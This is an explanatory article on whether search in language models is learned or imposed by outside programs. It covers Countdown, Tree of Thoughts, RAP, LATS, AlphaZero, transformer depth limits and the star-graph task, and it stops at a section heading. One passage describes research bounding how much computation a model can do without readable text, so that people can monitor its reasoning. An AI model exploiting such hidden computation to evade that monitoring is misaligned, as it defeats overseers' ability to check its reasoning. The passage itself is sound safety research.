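# Planning and search in language models: learned by the model or imposed from outside

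## What the question asks, and the background it needs

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one piece at a time. They can solve many problems that require trying options, looking ahead and backing out of dead ends, from number puzzles to board games. Researchers study how the models do this. In some systems, an ordinary computer program runs the search and calls the model for suggestions. In others, the model writes out its own attempts or gives an answer with no visible attempts. Researchers disagree about how much of the procedure the model has learned and how much people have imposed from outside.

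### One puzzle, solved three ways

Countdown, a numbers game, shows the difference on a small scale. The original is a round in a television show that Britain's Channel 4 has broadcast since 1982 (Alliot, 2015, *(The Final) Countdown*). Contestants get six numbers and may add, subtract, multiply and divide them to reach a target. Researchers mostly use a smaller version with three or four numbers. In one puzzle from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) requires the player to use every number exactly once. That rule excludes 25 + 3 + 4, which also makes 32 but leaves the 30 unused.

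A player starts the puzzle with four numbers and combines two at a time. The player can choose among 6 pairs and 4 operations at the first step, 3 pairs and 4 operations at the second, and 4 operations for the last pair, so there are only 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths. A fifth number raises the total to 46,080.

Suppose first that a program runs the search. It sends the model the four numbers and the target and requests possible first steps. The model returns, say, 25 + 3 = 28 and 30 − 25 = 5. The program stores both as branches, calls the model again to rate them, and continues from one. If it continues from 28, the next call may return 28 + 4 = 32, which leaves 32 and 30, and no operation on those two gives 32. The program drops that branch and returns to the other, which has 5, 3 and 4 left. Two calls later it has 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32. The model doesn't need to keep a record of the failed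 branch because the program does. A program that calls a model in a loop like this is called a harness, or scaffold.

A model can also do all of this in one continuous output. For example, it writes that 25 + 3 is 28 and 28 + 4 is 32, then that the 30 is still unused and it should go back and start with 30 − 25. The text serves as the list of branches, and the model's output determines when to abandon one.

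Or the model may output (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 straight away. The opening bracket already commits it to a certain form of answer. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives a harder example, in which a model must make 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97. It has to settle on dividing one difference by another before it outputs anything, as in (97 − 40) ÷ (14 − 11). The model chooses that structure internally. It could search rapidly through combinations or use a learned shortcut that never considers a second option, and the correct answer does not show which.

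### How a language model computes, and how it learns

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next in a large body of text. The network produces each token in one forward pass, in which the input goes through a fixed number of layers. Each layer transforms hidden numerical states called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the input, and runs the network again.

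The fixed number of layers limits how many steps of calculation a model can do in sequence within a single pass. A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, loosens this limit because each written token brings another pass, and later passes can use what the earlier ones produced. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of evaluating (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π, where the expression simplifies to 1. GPT-4o and Claude, two of the strongest models of the time, never gave that answer when they replied immediately. When told to think step by step, a model factors the two polynomials and cancels the common terms, which makes the answer easy to find.

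A base model is one whose only training has been to predict text. Xiang and colleagues argue that this training leaves a gap exactly where search should be, because people publish their solutions and seldom publish the failed attempts that came before. Their illustration is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around one point after another. The solution fits in a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of the 600 or so contestants found it. Most would have tried standard tools such as convex hulls, which lead nowhere here, and the published proof carries no trace of that. They write the real process as

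q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

where q is the question, s₁ to s_n are the published steps, a is the answer, and the z's are the thoughts that nobody wrote down. A base model's training text has the q, the s's and the a. This is a hypothesis about the data, and it holds only roughly: Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues looked for backtracking and checking in mathematical web text and found them infrequent, which is still more than none.

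Reinforcement learning can train a model without the missing thoughts. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and training raises the probability of outputs like those that scored well. If a verifier (a program or model that checks a step or an answer) can grade the result, nobody has to supply the correct steps. In the Countdown experiments of Gandhi and colleagues, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, and proper formatting earned a bonus of 0.1. A reasoning model has had further training, mostly of this kind, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces reasoning models to OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025.

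### Planning and search

Planning is choosing present steps based on a later goal or later consequences. Search is generating alternatives, judging them, and continuing from or abandoning them until one meets the goal. The literature often uses "planning" for both. For example, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deliberation over a sequence of actions to achieve a goal, which would cover either.

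Planning and search do not always occur together, however. A Countdown player who notices that 32 is 8 × 4, and that a 4 is available, can aim for 8 and go directly to 30 − 25 + 3. This is planning without search, because the goal shapes the first step and the player considers no alternatives. A program that works through all 1,152 paths in a fixed order, comparing each result with 32, searches exhaustively but does very little planning, since the target has no influence on what it tries next. Evidence that a model's activations carry information about a later goal is therefore evidence of planning, but it does not show whether the model compared any alternatives.

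In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) define the vocabulary of search for Countdown. A state is a position in the problem, such as having the numbers 5, 3 and 4 with 32 still to reach. Expanding a state means listing the states one step away from it, and the frontier is the set of states listed but not yet explored. Backtracking means returning to an earlier decision point after a dead end, and pruning means discarding a branch that looks unlikely to succeed.

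A heuristic is a rough estimate of how far a state is from the goal. One of their heuristics computes |T − Σnᵢ|, the gap between the target T and the sum of the remaining numbers n₁, n₂ and so on. After 30 − 25 = 5, the remaining numbers sum to 12, a gap of 20. After 25 + 3 = 28, they sum to 62, a gap of 30. The rule is crude, but here it ranks the branch that leads to the solution higher. A value function also estimates how promising a state is, and is often a trained network.

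Search algorithms differ mainly in which state they expand next. Breadth-first search expands every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away. The four-number puzzle has up to 24 states after one operation and 288 after two, so practical versions keep only the best few at each level. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end, then backs up to the most recent untried choice. It uses less memory, but it can spend a long time exploring the branches that follow a bad early choice.

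Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) suits problems too large to cover either way. It divides a limited number of trials among the branches. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) describe the cycle in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. Each trial starts at the current position and moves down the tree until it reaches a state at the edge. The program adds that state's successors to the tree, estimates its value, and passes the estimate back to every state along the route. It gives more trials to branches with better estimates so far, while also giving some preference to branches that have had few. When the trials run out, the program picks a move based on the results.

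### Where the search runs, and where the procedure came from

The choice between "learned" and "imposed" combines two separate questions. The first is where the search runs (its location), which could be in the model's activations, in text that the model writes, or in a program outside it. The second is how the search procedure came about (its origin). People may have written it, the model may have learned it by imitating records of other searches, or training with rewards may have produced it.

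Researchers use several pairs of terms that don't separate where planning happens from where it originates. Schultz and colleagues distinguish internal from external planning. Sang and colleagues distinguish "pipeline-based" systems, in which handcrafted logic constrains the model, from "model-native" ones, in which the ability is in the weights. The two pairs classify chain-of-thought prompting, where a person's prompt leads the model to write out its steps, differently. Schultz and colleagues count it as internal because the model develops the plan in its own text, but Sang and colleagues count it as pipeline-based because the structure comes from the prompt. Both are reasonable, since the first classification goes by location and the second by origin.

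Treating the questions separately gives nine combinations. When an outside program runs the search, people have normally written the search loop, so the question of origin becomes where the guidance for that loop comes from. Tree of Thoughts, a prompting framework from 2023, guides its search with ratings obtained by prompting an ordinary model. Schultz and colleagues ran MCTS around a model that had learned to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and those evaluations themselves come from a search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a game-playing program that acquired its judgement from the results of games against itself.

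Written search can have any of the three origins. People can put a worked tree search into the prompt for the model to follow, though this ties the model to the strategy in the example. Gandhi and colleagues trained their Stream of Search model on 500,000 written-out searches by simple programs. Only about 57% of those searches reached the target. Reward can also produce written search. Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, wrote out more checking and backtracking during training that rewarded correct answers on Countdown. It already did some of both before this training, so reward seems to have mostly strengthened an existing behavior.

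Search in activations is the hardest row to fill, because the output doesn't show it. No trained language model fits the cell for procedures written by people, because its weights come from training. The nearest candidates for the other two cells are small models that Qin and colleagues trained on Countdown puzzles. They trained one on records of depth-first search with an intermediate step removed, hypothesizing that it could work out the missing step internally. It solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, against 102 for a model trained on the complete records. Another model learned from correct solutions alone and then from reward. It then solved 42.5% of unseen puzzles in a single attempt, with no written trial and error.

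Neither result proves an inner search. The second model still lists its correct steps, so it does not answer in one pass. Before the reward training, it could already solve within 64 tries the puzzles it now solves on the first. The training may simply have made its first guess more likely to be right.

| Where the search runs | Written by people | Imitated from search records | Found through reward |
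|---|---|---|---|
| In activations | No example among trained language models | Candidate: Qin and colleagues' model trained on shortened search records | Candidate: Qin and colleagues' direct-solution model after reward training |
| In written text | A worked search in the prompt | Gandhi and colleagues' Stream of Search model | Qwen-2.5-3B trained on Countdown |
| In an outside program | Tree of Thoughts | MCTS around Schultz and colleagues' model, which learned from Stockfish | AlphaZero |

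### AlphaZero, an early case that mixes the cells

The grid classifies parts of systems better than whole systems. AlphaZero, for example, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone, has two components. One is a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the game's result, v. The other is a separate program that runs MCTS using the network.

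Training starts from random weights. Before each move the program runs a series of simulated continuations, which favour moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions, and moves that earlier simulations have seldom visited. The number of visits to each move then yields a second set of probabilities, π. AlphaZero chooses its moves from π, for both sides, until the game ends with a result z of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

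(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the probabilities π from the search. The third discourages large weights, and c sets how strongly. The next games use the updated network, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle works because π is usually better than p. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains that search may reveal a strong reply to a move the network favours, or show that a less obvious move leads to better positions. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the same effect on whole games, where those played with search are slightly better than the games already in the training store and gradually replace them. The stronger network then makes the search stronger. If the search mostly repeats the network's initial preferences, however, the network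 has little to learn from, even with many positions.

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero's network had learned to select which positions to examine, and this gave it much of what a conventional program gains by examining more of them.

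People wrote the search procedure, an outside program runs it, the network imitates its output, and the results of games supply the reward. This imitation is a form of distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the output of a slower process. But the network's target is π, the search's final preferences, and the loss does not include the tree of moves and replies that produced them. A network could match that target by learning to look ahead in its activations or by learning to recognise good moves without looking ahead, and the loss would be the same either way. Stream of Search, by contrast, trains a model on text that contains the search's intermediate states and dead ends.

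Zhang and colleagues expect agents built on language models to combine the two approaches, with structured search moving inside the model. In their view, reward would then train the model to make the decisions that the outer program now makes: when to explore another path, which branches to prune, and how long to deliberate before acting.

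## Prompting frameworks that run the search from outside

In 2023 several research groups wrapped an ordinary search program around a language model without changing the model's weights. If a model does much better with the program than without it, the improvement must therefore come from the search procedure or from information that the program adds. The success rates are dated because they come from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA, but the way these systems divide the work between model and program is still instructive.

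### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) borrows its design from artificial intelligence research of the 1950s, which described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. Each node holds the problem and the "thoughts" written so far. A thought is a piece of text small enough for the model to produce several different versions and big enough for it to judge whether each one helps. The people who set up the task choose the size, which is a word or two in a crossword and one equation in an arithmetic puzzle.

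The program then repeats a cycle:

1. It takes each stored state and asks the model for possible next thoughts.
2. It asks the model, in separate calls, to rate each state that results.
3. It keeps the *b* states with the best ratings, deletes the rest, and starts again from those.

This is breadth-first search with a limit on width. For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a depth-first version, which drops a branch when its rating falls below a threshold. In both versions, the model's ratings serve as the heuristic. Earlier game programs got their heuristics from hand-written rules, as Deep Blue did in chess, or from training, as AlphaGo did in Go.

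The best-known test in "Tree of Thoughts" is the Game of 24, which resembles Countdown with a fixed target. The player must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once. If the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, the program prompts the model for possible next steps. These include 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13, and 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. The program then prompts the model to rate whether each set of leftover numbers can still reach 24. For 10, 13 and 13, the model tries (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, and answers "impossible". It might rate 6, 9 and 13 more highly, since (13 − 9) × 6 = 24. The program collects three ratings for each set, because single ratings are noisy, and keeps the five best sets.

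In the second round, 6, 9 and 13 can become 7 and 9 (13 − 6 = 7) or 4 and 6 (13 − 9 = 4). No operation on 7 and 9 gives 24, but the third round finds that 4 × 6 does. A last call to the model assembles the full expression, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). This version never returns to a state it has deleted, so the search fails if all five remaining states are dead ends.

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games of 24. With chain-of-thought prompting, it solved 4%. With tree search, it solved 45% when the search kept one state per round and 74% when it kept five. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation, because the remaining numbers could not make 24.

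### Predicted states and real feedback

In Blocksworld, a standard planning task, a player moves coloured blocks one at a time to form the required stacks. The player has to track where every block is, but a chain that lists only moves leaves these positions implicit. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework called Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which uses a separate call after each proposed action to have the model describe the resulting state. The same model therefore proposes actions and simulates the world, and *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, treats this double use as the framework's main innovation.

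The surrounding program runs Monte Carlo tree search. As it moves down the tree from state *s*, it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(c(s, a)) )

Here Q is the estimated future reward of the action, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, c(s, a) is the state the action leads to, and w sets the balance between the two terms. The second term favors branches that have seldom been tried. When the search reaches the edge of the tree, the model proposes new actions and predicts their results, and the program follows one sequence of actions to an end to estimate their value. The reward for a step can include the probability the model gave to the action, or the model's answer when asked whether the step is correct.

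With 20 rounds of search, LLaMA-33B solved all the two-move Blocksworld problems, 88% of the four-move problems and 42% of the six-move problems, or 64% overall. With chain-of-thought prompting, it solved 17%, 2% and 0%. GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved 50%, 63% and 40% with chain-of-thought prompting, so LLaMA-33B with search roughly matched it on the six-move problems.

However, the program did more here than run the search loop. It also gave the model a list of the legal moves in each state, compared the predicted state with the goal, and added a very large reward when all the goal's conditions held. The plain chains were generated without this help.

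Neither Tree of Thoughts nor RAP finds out whether the model's picture of the situation is right. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), from Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, carries out each action in a real environment, such as a web shop or a Python interpreter, and stores the response in the tree. The model rates a state only after it has seen that response. The value of a state is

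V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

where LM is the model's rating, SC is higher for actions that the model proposes repeatedly when sampled several times, and λ sets the weight of each. When a branch fails, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the program puts that account into later prompts.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, each node in the LATS tree was a complete program. The model wrote tests for each exercise, and a program's reward was the share of tests it passed. LATS raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 92.7%. Most of that gain seems to come from the feedback rather than the tree, because Reflexion, which uses feedback to revise a single sequence of attempts, reached 91.0%. The tree mattered more for GPT-3.5, which scored 68.1% with Reflexion and 83.8% with LATS.

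The search must also be able to undo a step. In a text task, the program can do this by restoring an earlier version of the text, but it can't reverse a real purchase on a website that way.

| Framework | What the model supplies | What the program supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | Next thoughts, ratings of states, the final answer | The size of a thought, the stored tree, the choice of which states to keep or revisit |
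| Reasoning via Planning | Actions, predicted next states, ratings of steps | Monte Carlo tree search; in Blocksworld also the legal moves and the comparison with the goal |
| Language Agent Tree Search | Actions, ratings, accounts of failures, tests for code | Monte Carlo tree search, real results from tools; on one question-answering test also whether an answer is right |

### How accurate the judge has to be

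All three frameworks use ratings to decide where to look next. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how good those ratings must be by building artificial judges of known quality. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model, turned English questions from the Spider and Bird datasets into database queries and wrote short Python programs to solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The artificial judge had access to the correct result. It returned a truthful score *s* with probability τ and the opposite score, 1 − *s*, otherwise.

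The study compared tree search with two simpler ways to use a judge. Re-ranking samples a few complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. Iterative correction revises a complete answer over several rounds. Tree search did worse than both when τ was 0.8 or lower, and began to beat them only at about 0.9.

Tree search is more sensitive to the judge's errors than re-ranking because it uses the judge at every step, rather than once after the answers are complete. As a rough estimate, if a search has to make three correct choices in a row, a judge that is right 80% of the time gets all three right about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and one that is right 90% of the time does so about 73% of the time. Keeping several branches reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

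The real judges of the time were mostly not accurate enough. Chen and colleagues gave each judge a correct and an incorrect program and measured how often it scored the correct one higher, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-4-Turbo reached 76.5% and 76.2% on the two query collections and 93.8% on the mathematics problems. CodeLlama-13B reached 58.2%, 49.4% and 62.2% on the same three sets. Giving the judge the result of running the code raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on queries, but tree search still gained almost nothing over the simpler methods and took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

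Even with a perfect judge, tree search solved only 29.3% of the Bird queries and iterative correction 32.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues examined the 25 problems that only iterative correction had solved. In 12 of them, tree search had picked the wrong partial answer from several with the same score. This can easily happen early in the search, when no correct program has been found and every step scores zero.

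States in the Game of 24 are easier for the model to rate. With two or three numbers left, it can try a few combinations before giving a rating, and the program keeps five states in case the top one is wrong. The ratings are still essential in other tasks. When Zhou and colleagues removed the model's rating from LATS on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.37, slightly below the 0.38 that GPT-3.5 reached with repeated independent attempts and no tree search.

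A larger model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) found that larger models excel at generating steps but not at telling good ones from bad. LLM-Modulo, another planning framework, avoids this weakness by leaving the judging to outside checkers.

### Trees against repeated sampling

A tree search calls the model dozens of times, so comparing it with one chain of thought is unfair. It is fairer to compare it with many independent attempts by the same model that use a similar amount of computation in total.

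Yao and colleagues also sampled 100 chains for each Game of 24 puzzle. Taking the most common answer solved 9% of puzzles, and counting a puzzle as solved if any chain was right gave 49%. The second measure normally overstates performance because it assumes that someone can pick out the correct answer, but in this game a few lines of code can do that. A simple program that samples chains and checks them would therefore have gained 45 of the 70 points between a single chain and the tree. The remaining 25 points are a better measure of what the tree added by steering. The tree generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, against 6,700 for the 100 chains, but cost more ($0.74 against $0.47).

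Zhou and colleagues report a similar advantage on HotPotQA. With GPT-3.5, 250 independent attempts scored between 0.40 and 0.42, depending on the prompting method, while LATS scored 0.63 with 50 search rounds that expanded five options at a time. The system received feedback from the environment on whether each submitted answer was correct, which would not be available for a new question. The result shows that tree search can make good use of reliable feedback, but it overstates the benefit to expect without such feedback.

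The advantage disappears on school mathematics. Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, compared the methods on six tasks and found that a majority vote over independent chains beat tree search on GSM8K when both used the same number of tokens. Hao and colleagues' results on the same problems are consistent with this. RAP scored 48.6% with ten rounds of search, against 46.8% for a vote over ten chains, but each round of search takes more model calls than a chain.

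Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to know. It must be able to choose the right next step to write a correct chain, but to support a tree it needs only to list the possible steps, work out their results, recognise the goal and give rough ratings. A tree therefore helps when the right next step is hard to predict but a finished solution is easy to check.

They inspected 50 of the mathematics problems and found that 49 could be solved by repeatedly picking an equation with only one unknown. The next step in such a problem is nearly obvious, so tree search has few alternatives to compare. Voting is a better use of the tokens because it averages out occasional mistakes. No comparably simple rule is known for the Game of 24. When Kang and colleagues trained a model on 1,200 worked solutions to the game, it failed every test puzzle, whether it answered directly or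 wrote out its steps.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, give another reason why more sampling sometimes achieves little. Extra samples reduce random error but don't correct mistakes that all the attempts share. If most chains open a puzzle with the same bad equation, a vote will favour the wrong answer it leads to. Cai and colleagues count evaluation at matched budgets among the field's central open problems. The comparisons above are therefore better evidence than most, though none matches budgets in every respect.

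### Search around reasoning models

Reasoning models already write out alternatives and check their own work, so an outer program should have less to add. Two studies from 2026 suggest that such a program can still help, though in different ways from the early frameworks.

*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that guides two small reasoning models, of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. Such models often begin a step with a word that sets its direction, such as "Wait" before a check or "Alternatively" before a new approach. After each step, the program pauses the model, tries each of these words, and scores them by how likely they are to lead to a correct answer and how much progress they make towards the end. It then picks one at random, favouring high scores, and lets the model continue. The program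 looks only one step ahead and never returns to an earlier choice, so it explores much less than a full tree search would.

Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy rose by 4.0 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger, and the output became about 22% shorter. Search reduced the computation these models needed as well as making them more accurate, the reverse of the pattern in 2024. Part of the benefit came from sources other than search, however. The scorer had learned its preferences from a larger model, so the program brought in knowledge that the small model lacked. Outputs were also limited to 4,096 tokens, and finishing sooner can raise accuracy under such a limit. ThinkPrune, a competing method that shortens reasoning without this search, cut the smaller model's output by almost as much and raised its accuracy by 2.1 points.

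*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model's ratings with formal logic. After each reasoning step, the program has a model translate it into a formal language, and a logic solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If the step scores too low, the program deletes it and prompts the model for another, with a description of what failed. Checking adds at least one translation and one solver run per step, plus any steps the model has to rewrite.

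On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, this raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, from 54% to 80%. GPT-5-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 100% to 99.5%, and Gemini 2.5 fell from 88% to 86%. But on LogiQA, a harder set, GPT-5-nano gained four points and GPT-4o-mini lost seven.

The search improved the reasoning more clearly than the answers. For Gemini 2.5 on a third dataset, FOLIO, the share of steps that the solver could not verify fell from 76% to 28%, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points. An outer search can therefore help someone who needs a sound argument, even when it doesn't make the answers more accurate. Both studies used models much weaker than the best of 2026, and their results may not carry over to those.

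### What a gain from outside search can establish

With the same weights, GPT-4 solved 4% of the Game of 24 puzzles using a single chain of thought and 74% when an external program ran the search. The program had no skill at the game and only stored states and sorted them by GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 must therefore have been able to suggest useful steps and recognise many hopeless positions, but a single chain of thought did not use that knowledge.

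Kang and colleagues' air-travel task illustrates the same point more precisely. The model has to find a route between two cities using direct flights. To write the route in one go, it in effect needs a table of the next stop for every pair of current city and destination, which for 100 cities means about 10,000 entries. When a program runs breadth-first search, the model needs only a list of the direct flights from each city, which is far shorter. With the program, GPT-3.5 did slightly better on routes between large cities and much better on routes between mid-sized ones, where there are more cities to cover.

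Some of the original success in Blocksworld came from the program running the search, which listed the legal moves and tested for the goal. When Kang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the model doing both jobs, the plain tree search did worse than asking for the plan directly, because the model proposed illegal moves and the search built on them. Tree search became the best method only after the prompt made the model state why each move was legal before proposing it, for instance that it was holding one block and that nothing lay on top of the other.

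The experiments also cannot show that a model is unable to run the search loop itself. In the Game of 24, each worked example in the chain-of-thought prompt reached 24 in three equations, with no failed attempts. GPT-4 imitated that format, so its 4% success rate measures how often it could write a correct solution without trial and error. Yao and colleagues did not test whether it could try, fail and backtrack in its own text.

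Kang and colleagues ran a test of that kind on the air-travel task. They asked the model to write out the whole breadth-first search, including keeping the queue of cities to visit, checking for cities already seen and recognizing the destination. GPT-3.5 did about as well this way as with the outside program, even when the prompt described the algorithm without a worked example. GPT-4 did less well at writing out the search, particularly without examples, although it was generally better than GPT-3.5 when the program ran the loop. They suggest that GPT-4 had learned the algorithm less thoroughly in training.

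## How much search a model can do without writing anything down

In Kang and colleagues' air-travel task, the breadth-first search ran either in an outside program or in the model's own text. Both give the model many forward passes and a record of what it has tried. A model that must name its first move immediately has neither, so it must do any looking ahead in the activations of a single pass.

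### What a fixed number of layers allows

Almost all language models are transformers, a network design in which each layer works on every token at the same time. One pass can therefore do a lot of calculation in parallel. The fixed number of layers limits only calculations in which each step depends on the previous one.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, make this limit precise. They start from earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that a circuit of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of gate layers, however long the input becomes. Reachability in a directed graph is the problem of deciding whether a route leads from one given node to another when each link between nodes runs one way. It probably lies outside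 TC⁰, assuming that certain classes of problem are different, as complexity theorists widely believe.

Written tokens loosen this limit. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens. How much this adds depends on how *t* grows with the input length *n*:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can do |
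|---|---|
| About log *n* | Little more than before; probably still not reachability in directed graphs |
| About *n* | Simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states |
| About *n*² | Run a standard algorithm for reachability in directed graphs |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

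The constructions use a slightly idealized transformer, but the limits hold without those idealizations. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) likewise reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, and that written tokens take them beyond it.

These theorems are about inputs that grow without end, and they say much less about a graph of a particular size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. For any number of layers *d*, some transformer can decide reachability in every graph with up to

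2^((d − 20)/2)

nodes. That is 64 nodes for 32 layers, 1,024 for 40 and about a million for 60. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) connects this growth rate to a conjecture about parallel computers, which would rule out doing much better. A large model therefore has enough layers, in principle, for any graph that a person would draw by hand. However, the formula only guarantees that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

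*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates an upper limit on how many elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, a model can carry out one after another between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the number is at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations to the limit, which is 11,662 at the model's maximum length. This doesn't show how many moves ahead the model can look, because a single step of a search may use many of these operations. Models that feed their hidden states back into the network can run much longer unwritten calculations. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the limit for a model that revises its text over several rounds at 28.6 times that of an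 ordinary counterpart, if its intermediate states are unreadable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues want such numbers for safety reasons. If long calculations have to pass through written text, people can monitor a model's reasoning by reading the text.

### A puzzle with one hard step

Whether training finds suitable weights is a question for experiments. Many of them use a puzzle from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. A star graph has a start node in the middle and several arms of equal length. The model receives the edges in random order, together with the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path between them. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with start 4 and goal 7:

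```
        8 → 2 → 7   (goal)
      ↗
    4 → 5 → 10 → 6
      ↘
        9 → 1 → 3
```

The model receives the drawing's nine edges as a shuffled list, such as 2–7, 4–5, 9–1, 4–8, 10–6, 1–3, 8–2, 4–9, 5–10, followed by 4 and 7. The correct output is 4, 8, 2, 7.

The only hard step is choosing 8, because each later node has only one edge leading onward. Node 4 has edges to 8, 5 and 9, the three arms have the same length, and the labels are random, so the model can identify the right arm only by connecting its first node to the goal. This is easier working backwards. The edge into 7 comes from 2, the edge into 2 comes from 8, and the edge into 8 comes from 4, so every lookup has exactly one answer. Working forwards, the model would have to follow all three arms until one of them reached 7.

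Working backwards from the goal is planning without search, since the goal determines every lookup and there are no alternatives to consider, whereas following all the arms is search. A correct first node shows that the model did one of these within a single pass, but it doesn't show which one.

### The copying shortcut

During training, a language model predicts each token from all the correct earlier tokens. When it has to predict the 2 in the path above, its input already includes the 8, so it can find the edge that starts with 8 and copy the other end without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

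They argue that the shortcut also spoils the learning of the first node. The model could have learned from the later nodes how the path runs back from the goal, but it learns nothing more from them once it can copy them. Only the first node is left, and it gives an all-or-nothing signal. Suppose the model must combine *l* lookups and has *c* candidate operations for each. Only one of the cˡ combinations gives the right node. With ten candidates and four lookups, that is one in 10,000. Training works by small improvements, but here a combination with three correct lookups scores no better than one with none.

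To test this, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 star graphs each. They used a small transformer, the older language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The networks learned the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they picked an arm at chance level, which is 50% with two arms and 20% with five. The researchers then gave the networks a randomly chosen first node. In almost every setting, the networks followed that arm to its end, whether or not the goal was there, as they would if they had learned the shortcut.

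Writing the path in reverse solved the problem. A model that starts from 7 can find 2, 8 and 4 by simple lookups, and even networks trained from scratch learned to do this. In a further experiment, the researchers hid the earlier nodes during training, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, and the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests it discovered the backward route by itself.

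This failure is different from the better-known problem of small errors accumulating. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has about a 13% chance of writing 200 tokens without a mistake, but it may still have learned a good plan, and outside search can catch its mistakes. The star-graph models never learned which arm to choose. An outside program could use them to solve the puzzle by trying each arm and checking where it ends, but then the program would be looking ahead, not the model.

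### Is next-token training to blame?

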